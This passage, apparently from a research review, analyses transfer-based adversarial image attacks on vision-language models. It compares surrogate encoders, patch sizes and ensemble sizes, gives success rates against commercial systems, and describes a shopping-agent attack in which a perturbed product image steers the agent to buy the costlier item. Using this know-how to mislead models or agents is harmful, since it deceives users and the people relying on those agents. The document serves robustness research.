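*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* contains a small test with complete models as surrogates and GPT-4o as the target. GPT-4o saw a screenshot of a shopping site with a cheap and an expensive product and had to choose where to click. The attack altered the picture of the expensive product, with a budget of 8, and succeeded if GPT-4o picked that product despite an instruction to buy the cheaper one. Without an attack, GPT-4o picked the expensive product in 2% of the 200 cases.

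| Complete models used as surrogates | Success on GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16 |
| Both | 41 |
| Both, with MiniGPT-4 | 43 |
| Both, with MiniGPT-4 and InternVL | 45 |

The paper calls these values descriptive and rounded. The last two increases amount to about four cases each and could easily be chance, but the jump to 41% is too large for that. Even if the two separate attacks had succeeded on entirely different screenshots, choosing the right one each time would have reached only 29%. Optimising against both models at once must therefore have found perturbations that optimising against either one alone did not, as one would expect if a large part of each model's gradient was not shared by the other.

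The language models' contribution is less clear. The attack's loss has two terms. One goes through the complete model and raises the probability of the wrong click, and the other acts only on the image encoder and moves the product's embedding towards those of cheap goods. With full access to a Qwen-VL agent, the complete-model term alone succeeded 45% of the time, the encoder term alone 39%, and the two together 82%. The paper attributes the transfer to what CLIP-based models have in common, which would be a property of their encoders, but it did not test this by attacking the encoders of Qwen-VL and LLaVA without their language models. In the same benchmark, X-Transfer, an attack designed for CLIP encoders, reached 36% on GPT-4o, compared with 41% for the attack using two complete models.

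## CLIP, DINOv2 and BLIP-2 encoders measured in one experiment

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and BLIP-2 encoders while choosing surrogates for M-Attack-V2, their successor to M-Attack. The ten encoders were three CLIP models from OpenAI, three CLIP models trained on LAION data, three sizes of DINOv2, and the image encoder of BLIP-2. They used each encoder to perturb 1,000 images to match chosen target images, then ran the perturbed images through the other nine. They call the scores "embedding transferability" but don't define them. The scores are evidently cosine similarities between each perturbed image and its target, computed with an encoder that wasn't used to perturb the image.

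The table gives the scores for three of the ten targets.

| Surrogate | Patch size | Target: CLIP B/16 | Target: CLIP B/32 | Target: DINOv2-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 14 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| CLIP L/14 (LAION) | 14 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| CLIP B/16 | 16 | – | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| CLIP B/16 (LAION) | 16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| CLIP B/32 | 32 | 0.55 | – | 0.11 |
| CLIP B/32 (LAION) | 32 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
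| BLIP-2 | 14 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2-small | 14 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2-base | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | – |
| DINOv2-large | 14 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The second row is probably mislabelled, because the paper's list of models has no LAION-trained L/14, only two larger LAION encoders with the same patch size.

### Comparing surrogates on one target

Each column has a single target, so scores within a column can be compared. With CLIP B/16 as the target, the other CLIP encoders scored 0.45 to 0.57, BLIP-2 0.45 and the DINOv2 encoders 0.31 to 0.41. With DINOv2-base as the target, the other DINOv2 encoders scored higher, at 0.32 and 0.45, than the CLIP encoders, at 0.11 to 0.24. In the full table, the CLIP surrogates averaged 0.10 to 0.17 higher than the DINOv2 surrogates on each of the six CLIP targets.

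Patch size can't fully explain this. Two of the CLIP encoders use patch size 14, as DINOv2 does, yet both scored higher than any DINOv2 encoder on CLIP B/16, which uses patch size 16. They scored only 0.13 and 0.24 against DINOv2-base, even though their patch size matches.

However, besides sharing an objective, all three DINOv2 encoders learned by imitating a larger DINOv2 model. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, this training hid no image patches, so their task differed somewhat from the full DINOv2 objective.

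Despite these similarities, transfer within the DINOv2 family sometimes failed. Perturbations from DINOv2-large scored 0.12 on DINOv2-small, while those from five of the six CLIP encoders scored 0.21 to 0.27. DINOv2-large was also the weakest of the three DINOv2 surrogates on six of the seven targets outside its family, which suggests that an encoder's size matters too.

Zhao and colleagues dropped BLIP-2 and DINOv2-large from further tests because of poor transfer. But BLIP-2 was not unusually weak, since it scored higher than OpenAI's CLIP L/14 on six of the eight targets used to test both, and equalled it on another. BLIP-2's results also aren't evidence about captioning as an objective, because its encoder was frozen during caption training.

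### Why scores on different targets are not comparable

Across the full table, DINOv2 surrogates averaged 0.32 on CLIP targets, and CLIP surrogates averaged 0.17 on DINOv2 targets. DINOv2 perturbations therefore seem to transfer to CLIP almost twice as well as CLIP perturbations do to DINOv2. But the table doesn't give the similarity between the images before the attack, and that baseline is rarely zero, even for unrelated photographs.

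In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the average similarity between an encoder's output vectors over all pairs of 5,000 COCO photographs. It was 0.47 for CLIP's vision transformer, 0.56 for an ImageNet ResNet-18, and 0.99 for an untrained ResNet with random weights. They attribute this similarity to the nonlinear steps between a network's layers, which squeeze the output vectors into a narrow cone.

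In CLIP's case the vectors are also off-centre. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the image vectors of CLIP B/32 form a shell around a point well away from the origin. Write each vector as m + r, where m is the average vector and r the image's own deviation from it, and let s be the typical length of r. For two unrelated images the deviations cancel on average, which leaves

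average similarity ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

Levi and Gilboa measured ‖m‖/s as 0.94. The square of this ratio is 0.884, which gives 0.884/1.884, or 0.47. Liang and colleagues obtained the same figure by comparing the photographs directly. The training objective may produce this offset. Levi and Gilboa moved the image vectors towards the origin and away from it, and found that CLIP's loss was close to its lowest at the original position.

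DINOv2 should have a much lower baseline, because Oquab and colleagues included a spreading term in its loss. Evenly spread unit vectors have a mean close to zero, and the average similarity over many pairs is almost exactly the squared length of that mean. Encoders trained without captions can still have a high baseline. Liu and colleagues compared images that each showed a different letter or digit, and found an average similarity of 0.877 with the original DINO, which has no spreading term, and 0.713 with a CLIP model trained on the same data.

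The figure of 0.47 cannot fill the gap in the table, because most scores on CLIP B/32 are below it. The images Zhao and colleagues used evidently had a lower baseline than the COCO photographs. An attack aimed at the target image should not normally lower the similarity, so the lowest score in each column is a rough upper limit on that column's baseline. By this reasoning, the baselines were at most 0.21 to 0.34 for the six CLIP targets and at most about 0.1 for the three DINOv2 targets.

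Differences of that size could explain DINOv2's apparent advantage. Attacks made with DINOv2-base scored 0.37 on CLIP B/16, and attacks made with CLIP B/16 scored 0.18 on DINOv2-base. If unaltered images had a similarity of 0.30 in CLIP B/16 and 0.05 in DINOv2-base, the DINOv2 attacks would have raised similarity by 0.07 and the CLIP attacks by 0.13, making CLIP the better surrogate. These baselines are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the table.

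Subtracting the baselines would still not put the encoders on a common scale. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that as an image rotates, similarity falls fastest in DINOv2 and stays relatively high in SigLIP. The same change to a picture can therefore cause a large drop in one encoder and a small one in another. A fairer measure would divide the rise in similarity by the rise that an attacker with full access to the target achieves, but the table's entries for that attacker are blank.

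The same problem affects the averages that Zhao and colleagues give for each surrogate. DINOv2-small averages 0.37 and CLIP B/16 averages 0.34. No encoder is tested against itself, so DINOv2-small's average includes one fewer of the low-scoring DINOv2 targets than CLIP B/16's. On the eight targets they share, the averages are 0.37 and 0.36.

### Pairs of encoders on commercial systems

Zhao and colleagues then attacked three commercial systems from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of encoders with the same patch size. The paper's labels L16 and L32 appear to mean the LAION-trained versions of CLIP B/16 and B/32, so two of the pairs combine OpenAI's version of an encoder with LAION's. The table gives success rates in percent.

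| Surrogate pair | Patch size | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-small and DINOv2-base | 14 | 91 | 81 | 5 |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 | 94 | 92 | 6 |
| CLIP B/16, OpenAI and LAION | 16 | 96 | 91 | 16 |
| CLIP B/32, OpenAI and LAION | 32 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

Perturbations made with only two encoders, both trained without captions, led GPT-4o to describe something like the chosen image 91% of the time. Pulfer and colleagues found that DINOv2's perturbations had hardly any effect on other self-supervised encoders, but they used much fainter perturbations and different targets.

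The top two rows give the best comparison of objectives because their patch size is the same. The rates probably rest on 100 images, the paper's usual number, so the gaps on GPT-4o and Claude could easily be chance. The 11-point gap on Gemini is harder to attribute to chance. CLIP also did better on a stricter measure, the share of descriptions that contained every keyword for the target image. On GPT-4o, the share was 24% for CLIP and 15% for DINOv2, and on Gemini it was 23% and 11%. On the lenient measure, which requires only one keyword, the two pairs were within two points on both systems.

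That pattern fits the expectation that an image can move closer to its target in DINOv2's space partly by matching properties that no description would mention. The evidence is weak because one of the two CLIP encoders is far larger than either DINOv2 model.

Patch size made a much bigger difference than training objective. On Claude 3.7, moving from patch size 14 to 32 within the CLIP family raised the success rate from 6% to 70%, while switching between DINOv2 and CLIP at patch size 14 changed it by one percentage point. The DINOv2 and CLIP B/32 pairs also differ in patch size, and comparing only those two would suggest that training on image-caption matching makes an encoder a far better surrogate for Claude but a worse one for GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment doesn't show whether a self-supervised encoder with large patches would also succeed on Claude, because every DINOv2 encoder in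 it has patch size 14.

The similarity scores did not predict these results. The LAION-trained CLIP B/32 had the highest average score of the ten surrogates, 0.40, but the pair that included it was the weakest on both GPT-4o and Gemini.

In earlier work by the same team, Li and colleagues found a similar split when they removed one encoder at a time from M-Attack's set of three CLIP models. Without CLIP B/32, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o, and it rose slightly on Gemini 2.0. B/32 also did best when Jia and colleagues tested single CLIP encoders on Claude 3.5.

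Li and colleagues also tried BLIP-2's encoder in place of a second CLIP model, and attack success rose on GPT-4o and Gemini but fell on Claude. They suggest that Claude responds more to consistent overall content than to detail. BLIP-2's encoder has patch size 14, so if it replaced the patch-32 CLIP model, the change in patch size alone could explain the drop.

### How patch size can outweigh the objective

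Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the patch grid, which made even overlapping crops of one picture give nearly unrelated gradients. The gradients also spike at a few pixels, and spikes one pixel apart in two gradients add nothing to their cosine similarity. For example, (0, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0) differ only by a one-pixel shift, but their cosine similarity is zero.

These measurements concern shifts within one network, but the patch boundaries of two networks with different patch sizes rarely coincide either. In an image 224 pixels wide, the grids for patch sizes 14 and 16 share only one interior line in each direction, at pixel 112, and the grids for 14 and 32 share none. Two encoders could therefore respond to the same content in a picture and still have gradients that are largest at different pixels.

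M-Attack-V2 reduces the problem by averaging the gradients of several random crops. The paper treats each crop's gradient as the sum of a part common to all crops and a part specific to that crop. If the specific part has variance σ², and its average correlation between crops is ρ, then after averaging K crops the variance is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

Averaging gradients over ten crops leaves a tenth of their variance if they are uncorrelated, and up to 28% if their correlation is 0.2. The similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from almost zero in M-Attack to about 0.2 in M-Attack-V2. Zhao and colleagues did not average over crops when they measured the ten encoders, so the similarity scores probably understate how well the full attack can transfer.

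Averaging over crops shifts the patch grid but changes its scale only a little. In M-Attack, each crop covers between half and all of the image's area and is enlarged to full size. A 14-pixel patch then covers roughly 10 to 14 pixels of the original image, and a 32-pixel patch covers roughly 23 to 32. If M-Attack-V2 crops in the same range, a patch-14 encoder's patches never cover as much of the original image as a patch-32 encoder's.

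Mismatched grids explain only part of the similarity scores, because they lowered the scores much more when the target had large patches. On CLIP B/32, the other patch-32 encoder scored 0.58, while the CLIP encoders with smaller patches scored only 0.34 to 0.39, not far above DINOv2's 0.30 to 0.32. On CLIP B/16, the patch-32 encoders scored 0.53 and 0.55, almost as high as the 0.57 from the encoder with the matching patch size. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer across patch sizes is the hardest kind, but these scores support that mainly for targets with large patches.

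The networks' first layer may explain this. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 values, and a B-size vision transformer turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, so it can in principle keep all the information. A patch of 32 by 32 contains 3,072 values, which the network must also reduce to 768, so at least three quarters of the independent ways to change the patch have no effect on the encoder. Much of a perturbation computed on small patches may consist of changes that an encoder with large patches discards. A perturbation computed on large patches is computed only from changes that survive the reduction, and an encoder with smaller patches can usually detect those too. Li and colleagues' pictures of perturbations are consistent with this, showing fine detail for patch sizes 14 and 16 and broader structure for 32.

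If this is right, Claude 3.7 may have had an encoder with large patches, or an earlier step, such as resizing, may have removed fine detail from the image. Anthropic has not published the design. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of pairs on newer systems. Attacks using the older AttackVLM method with a single CLIP encoder succeeded on at most 3% of images against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two strongest GPT-6 models they tested, too few to compare patch sizes.

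## Adding more encoders of the same family

Most attacks on commercial systems compute one perturbation by averaging gradients from several CLIP encoders. Attackers can easily add more encoders, because developers have released dozens. How much each added encoder improves transfer depends on how similar the encoders' gradients are, including the parts that don't help against the target.

### What averaging removes

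The variance formula that Zhao and colleagues derived for averaged crops also applies to averaged encoders. Here μ is the part of the gradient that all the surrogates share and that also works on the target, and each surrogate adds a residual that doesn't. Let s be the variance of each residual and r the average correlation between the residuals of two surrogates. Averaging N surrogates leaves μ unchanged. The squared length of the summed residuals contains N terms of size s and N(N − 1) cross terms of size rs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the averaged residual:

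s/N + (N − 1)rs/N

This equals rs + (1 − r)s/N, and only the second term shrinks as N grows.

If s = 1 and r = 0.6, four encoders leave a variance of 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, and eight leave 0.125 + 0.525 = 0.65. Doubling the ensemble lowers the variance by only 0.05, and no number of encoders can bring it below 0.60. If the residuals were uncorrelated, four encoders would leave 0.25 and eight would leave 0.125.

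The table also gives the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and μ, assuming μ has a squared length of 0.1 and is at right angles to the residuals.

| Encoders | Variance, r = 0.6 | Similarity to μ, r = 0.6 | Variance, r = 0 | Similarity to μ, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
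| 64 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.016 | 0.93 |

These values of r are illustrative, and the right value also depends on the target. Suppose all CLIP encoders are sensitive to some pattern that other encoders ignore. If the target has a CLIP encoder, that sensitivity is useful and belongs to μ; otherwise it belongs to the residuals and raises r. The gradient bias that Yu and colleagues found in both a transformer and a convolutional CLIP encoder may be an example. An ensemble of CLIP encoders could therefore keep improving against CLIP-based systems after it stops improving against others.

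### Success and the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how success grows with the size of the ensemble. They drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 surrogates from a pool of 64 image classifiers. The architectures ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, but almost all the surrogates had learned only to name ImageNet classes, so by training objective they were close to one family. (BEiT, which first learned to predict hidden patches, is an exception.) With a budget of 8, the attack tried to make seven other classifiers name a chosen class, such as cat or ship. The success rate roughly followed

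success = α log N + C

where α and C depend on the target model and the chosen class. Each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The rule must break down eventually because success cannot exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to lower the budget to 2 to keep the rate from reaching that limit too early.

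Steady growth up to 64 surrogates suggests that the classifiers' residuals are only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues also found that, with plain averaging, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they went from 1 surrogate to 30, which would not happen if the gradients had much in common. Plain averaging gained less from extra surrogates than optimisers that favour directions common to the surrogates, so they used one of those optimisers for their main results.

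Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about surrogates drawn independently from a population of models. The perturbation's average loss over that population approaches the lowest possible value, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the same rate the variance formula gives when r = 0. They acknowledge that their own surrogates are not independent draws, because all were trained on ImageNet. The theorem also concerns the best perturbation for the surrogates' population, which may not be the best one for a model outside it.

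They also tested adversarial images built with the classifiers on LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision, which are outside that population. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but it was low for small ensembles. The rate of increase varied widely between systems, and Phi-3-vision was the hardest to mislead.

A separate experiment used up to 12 encoders from the CLIP family, including one SigLIP model, and success again rose with the number of encoders. With all 12 and a budget of 16, GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object for 86% of images and Claude 3.5 for 73%, averaged over five objects. Success varied more by object than by system, with rates across nine systems of 88% to 99% for cats and 42% to 55% for cars. M-Attack had reached only 29% on Claude 3.5 with three CLIP encoders, but the difference doesn't show what the nine extra encoders contributed, because M-Attack had to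 reproduce the theme of a whole picture and this experiment required only a mention of one common object.

### Choosing from a pool of CLIP encoders

Computing a gradient on every surrogate at every step becomes slow as the ensemble grows. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only a few encoders from a large pool at each step. Its selection rule comes from the problem of a gambler who must divide plays between slot machines that have paid well and ones that have hardly been tried. The rule favours the encoders that the current perturbation fools least, because they leave the most room for improvement. It also gives extra weight to rarely used encoders, because there is little information about them.

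The smallest pool had 16 encoders, four each of ResNet, ConvNeXt and two sizes of vision transformer. The pool of 32 added more transformers, and the pool of 64 added much larger ones, along with two CoCa models, which are trained on captioning as well as matching. No pool included an encoder used by the targets.

X-Transfer produces one fixed perturbation for all images, with a budget of 12. Huang and colleagues measured success as the share of a system's normal score that the perturbation removed, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a 75% success rate. The labelling column below is an average over nine CLIP encoders and eight datasets. The other columns are averages over four vision-language systems: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2.

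| Encoders in the pool | Used at each step | Labelling images | Captions (MSCOCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 26.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2 | 32.2 | 25.6 | 31.7 |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6 | 43.9 | 32.8 | 38.3 |

On labelling, the first four doublings added about 5 points each, the next added 4.4 and the last only 2.0. This growth is slower than the logarithmic rule predicts and closer to what correlated residuals would produce. On the vision-language systems, going from 32 encoders to 64 increased the damage to captions by more than the previous doubling had, but it barely changed attack success on OK-VQA and slightly reduced it on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs.

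Counting encoders overestimates the variety in each pool. The pools of 32 and 64 both include three pairs of checkpoints from consecutive epochs of the same training run, and the largest also has three versions of one big ConvNeXt. The residuals in such a pair should be almost identical, so the second checkpoint adds very little.

X-Transfer's success seems to depend far more on its pool of encoders than on how it scores them for selection, although Huang and colleagues credit much of it to the scoring. In their tests on labelling, a single surrogate gave a success rate of 48.4%, choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, and the full scoring rule gave 69.2%. Random choice therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the gain. With the same pool, using one encoder per step did about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.

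All four vision-language systems contain encoders from the CLIP family, so these results concern transfer within that family. Even so, the attack's effect depended heavily on the rest of the system. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use the same EVA-CLIP encoder, but the perturbation from the largest pool lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score by 29% and BLIP-2's by 64%. The two systems process images at different resolutions, which may account for some of that gap.

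### Four, six and eight encoders

A targeted attack from 2026 uses an ensemble of eight CLIP-based encoders and was also tested with smaller ensembles. The attacked systems were seven open models from the InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Ovis2 families. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the system's caption closer to the target's description than to the original's.

| Encoders | Average success (%) | InternVL3-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Hours for 1,000 images |
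|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 83.0 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 86.8 | 30.7 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 57.2 |

The last two encoders raised the success rate by an average of 1.3 points and nearly doubled the running time. The gains leveled off partly because success rates were already close to 100%. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the hardest of the seven targets for the full ensemble, the last two encoders helped almost as much as the two before them. An ensemble from the CLIP family can therefore transfer well to systems with their own encoders, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. However, the success criterion was lenient, because a caption only had to be closer to one description than to the other.

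In the small GPT-4o test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, gains levelled off after only two complete models, perhaps because two strong surrogates already capture most of what CLIP-based models have in common. Shahgir and colleagues report higher success with five encoders than with three, but the five include DINOv2 and InternVL3's encoder, so the training objectives changed along with the number of encoders.

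### How much one family can vary

The eight encoders in the 2026 attack were trained in the same general way, but on at least five image-caption datasets. One is a ConvNeXt and the other seven are vision transformers, two of which were trained with SigLIP's loss. The set is narrow in other ways, since all seven transformers have patch size 14 and the encoders in each of two pairs differ mainly in input resolution.

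Across 1,000 images, the ten directions in which the encoders' embeddings varied most had an average alignment of 0.60 between encoders, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten directions in which they varied least had an alignment of 0.12, and random directions had 0.01. The encoders therefore arrange images similarly at a broad level but are much less alike in finer distinctions. This alignment is between embeddings, not gradients with respect to pixels, so it is not an estimate of r.

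The attack in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) uses an even more varied set of 19 CLIP models. One labels 71.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly and another 83.4%, and their input sizes range from 224 to 384 pixels. Differences in architecture can greatly affect transfer within the family. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from CLIP's ResNets transferred poorly to its transformers, although those from the transformers transferred to the ResNets.

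Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of encoders can matter when the number stays the same. They started with two CLIP B/32 encoders, one from OpenAI and one trained on LAION data, and added different pairs of CLIP encoders. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column gives the share of GPT-4o's descriptions that contained every keyword for the target image.

| Added to the two B/32 encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o, all keywords |
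|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 59 | 70 | 13 |
| B/16 (OpenAI) and B/16 (LAION) | 99 | 90 | 68 | 26 |
| B/16 (LAION) and G/14 (LAION) | 99 | 93 | 73 | 23 |
| B/16 (OpenAI) and G/14 (LAION) | 99 | 97 | 67 | 40 |

Adding two more encoders greatly improved the results on GPT-4o and Gemini but made little difference on Claude. The original two had the same architecture and patch size, so their residuals were probably highly correlated, and encoders with smaller patches would have lowered that correlation.

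The last two rows differ only in which version of B/16 the ensemble includes. The two versions have the same patch size and objective but were trained on different data, and replacing LAION's with OpenAI's raised the strictest measure on GPT-4o from 23% to 40%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the test used few images and Zhao and colleagues picked the last combination for its results on these same systems.

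## Mixing encoders with different training objectives

If CLIP encoders share much of their residuals, an attacker may gain more from one unrelated encoder than from another CLIP. The risk is that an encoder with a different objective also has less of the gradient that works on the target. By the variance formula for averaged encoders, four surrogates whose residuals have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 leave a variance of 0.70. Suppose the attacker replaces one of them with an encoder whose residual is just as large but uncorrelated with the rest. The three remaining encoders contribute six cross terms of 0.6 and the newcomer contributes none, so the variance becomes

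(4 + 6 × 0.6) / 16 = 0.475

Let a be the newcomer's useful signal as a fraction of the signal in each of the others. The average signal is then (3 + a)/4 instead of 1, and the swap improves the ratio of signal to residual if

(3 + a)/4 > √(0.475/0.70) ≈ 0.824

The added encoder therefore breaks even when it is just under 0.3 times as useful as each CLIP encoder. If it were equally useful, it would raise the ratio by 21%, and if it had no useful signal, it would lower the ratio by 9%. The break-even value would rise to 0.61 if the correlation between the CLIP encoders were 0.2 instead of 0.6.

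Adding an encoder is easier to justify than swapping one. A fifth encoder with an uncorrelated residual improves on the four CLIPs once *a* exceeds about 0.17. But the attacker could add a fifth CLIP instead, and the new encoder beats that only when *a* exceeds about 0.24. A test that only compares the five encoders with the original four CLIPs can therefore favor an encoder that helps less than a fifth CLIP would.

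### Three families in one loss

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that attacks built on one family of models overfit to how that family represents images. Their method, MPCAttack, uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders with patch sizes 14, 16 and 32, the base-size DINOv2, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. InternVL3-1B also writes captions for the original and target images. CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a vector, which the attack blends with CLIP's vector for the corresponding image, giving the image vector 60% of the weight.

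The attack scales each family's vector to length 1 and joins the three end to end. Let s_t be the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of the altered image and the target image, and s_o the similarity between those of the altered image and the original. The core of the loss is

L = −log( exp(s_t/τ) / ( exp(s_t/τ) + exp(s_o/τ) ) )

with τ set at 0.2. A further factor adjusts the balance between approaching the target image and leaving the original.

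Li, Xu and colleagues describe this as adaptively balancing the families, but the formula gives each family a fixed weight. Each joined vector has length √3, so the similarity between two of them is the plain average of the three family similarities:

s = ( s_CLIP + s_InternVL3 + s_DINOv2 ) / 3

Raising any one of these by 0.03 raises s by 0.01, whatever the other two are. The loss changes how strongly it pulls the image towards the target and pushes it away from the original as the attack proceeds, but all three families keep equal weight in both. MPCAttack therefore differs from ordinary averaging mainly in its push away from the original image and its use of captions.

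In ablation tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, removing any family of encoders lowered attack success, and removing CLIP lowered it most. They attribute CLIP's larger effect to its resemblance to the encoders in vision-language systems. But removing CLIP takes away three of the five encoders, and presumably the captions too, while removing either of the other families takes away only one encoder. The test therefore doesn't show that one CLIP encoder contributes more than one DINOv2 encoder.

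Replacing the CLIP encoders with SigLIP 2 also reduced transfer. SigLIP 2's training combines several objectives, so this result suggests that combining objectives in one encoder is not enough to make it a good surrogate. The swap also changed the patch sizes, since the largest SigLIP 2 encoder uses 16 and the CLIP encoder it replaced uses 14. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made little difference, which is unsurprising because the two encoders share most of their losses.

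### Adding the other families to an existing attack

To test the surrogates separately from the new loss, Li, Xu and colleagues added the other two families to M-Attack, which normally uses three CLIP encoders. The table gives targeted success rates in percent on 1,000 images, with a similarity threshold of 0.5.

| Target | M-Attack, CLIP only | M-Attack, three families | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
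| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 24.2 | 32.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 31.0 | 33.0 | 58.2 |
| Average | 44.1 | 51.6 | 63.3 |

On average, the extra families added 7.5 points and the rest of MPCAttack added another 11.7. The gain on GLM-4.1V is no larger than sampling error, and M-Attack's untargeted success on that system fell from 61.2% to 59.2%. Li, Xu and colleagues also added the families to FOA-Attack, a 2025 method that matches patch vectors as well as whole-image vectors. FOA-Attack's targeted success rose by 4 to 13 points on the four systems.

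The 11.6-point gain on InternVL3-8B needs a separate check because one of the new surrogates, InternVL3-1B, comes from the same series. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1B and 8B models start from the same vision encoder, InternViT-300M. Their developers then trained every layer of each model, so the two encoders have the same design and starting weights but different final weights. Using InternVL3-1B as a surrogate to attack InternVL3-8B is therefore partly an attack within one family.

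Shared weights can't explain all the gains. Attack success rose by 9.7 points on LLaVA, whose encoder Zhang and colleagues list as a CLIP model. It rose by two fifths on Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder, though from a low base. However, Li, Xu and colleagues compared three encoders with what were presumably five, and they didn't test M-Attack with two more CLIPs, so some of the gain may come from using more encoders. The joint attack on DINO and MAE, which beat attacks on either encoder alone against classifiers, also lacked a control for the number of encoders.

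### Swapping one encoder at a fixed number

Zhao and colleagues tested several pairs of encoders alongside their two CLIP B/32 encoders. Some pairs included a DINOv2, so these tests compare mixed and all-CLIP sets of four. The first row below is the all-CLIP set they chose, and in each of the other rows DINOv2 replaces one of its encoders. The figures are success rates in percent, except in the last column, which again gives the strictest keyword measure.

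| Added to the two B/32 encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 and CLIP G/14 | 99 | 97 | 67 | 40 |
| CLIP B/16 and DINOv2-base | 98 | 96 | 63 | 19 |
| DINOv2-base and CLIP G/14 | 97 | 93 | 65 | 28 |
| CLIP B/16 and DINOv2-small | 97 | 90 | 59 | 25 |

Zhao and colleagues chose the first set for its results on these systems, so a fairer comparison includes the two other all-CLIP sets they tested. The three all-CLIP sets averaged 99% on GPT-4o, 93% on Gemini and 69% on Claude, while the three sets with a DINOv2 encoder averaged 97%, 93% and 62%.

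Swapping in DINOv2 seems to have made little difference to transfer on GPT-4o and Gemini and may have reduced it on Claude. The evidence for harm on Claude is weak because the gap is less than twice its standard error, assuming the runs are independent. There was also hardly any room for improvement on GPT-4o. In the second row, DINOv2-base has the same patch size as the encoder it replaced, which makes this the best-controlled swap in that respect, but DINOv2-base is far smaller.

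### Adding two models on current systems

The results of a second experiment in the same paper are more favourable to mixing. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with three sets of surrogates on six commercial systems and compared it with MPCAttack. Each test used 100 image pairs, a budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
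|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIPs | 76 | 60 | 61 | 95 | 98 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIPs, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 83 | 73 | 75 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| M-Attack-V2, three CLIPs, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 81 | 74 | 62 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| MPCAttack, three CLIPs, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 49 | 48 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Adding InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to the four CLIPs raised success by 13 points on Astra, 14 on Sol and 7 on Luna. On the stricter keyword measure, the share of descriptions containing every keyword rose on five of the six systems, including from 20% to 29% on Astra, from 16% to 28% on Sol and from 35% to 49% on Gemini. It fell slightly on Claude.

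Success rates on Claude, Grok and Gemini were too high for the comparison to be very informative. A lower budget would have left more room for differences on some systems. At a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 with four CLIPs succeeded on 69% of images against Gemini 3.8 Flash and on 44% to 51% against the three GPT-6 models. Zhao and colleagues did not test the mixed sets at that budget.

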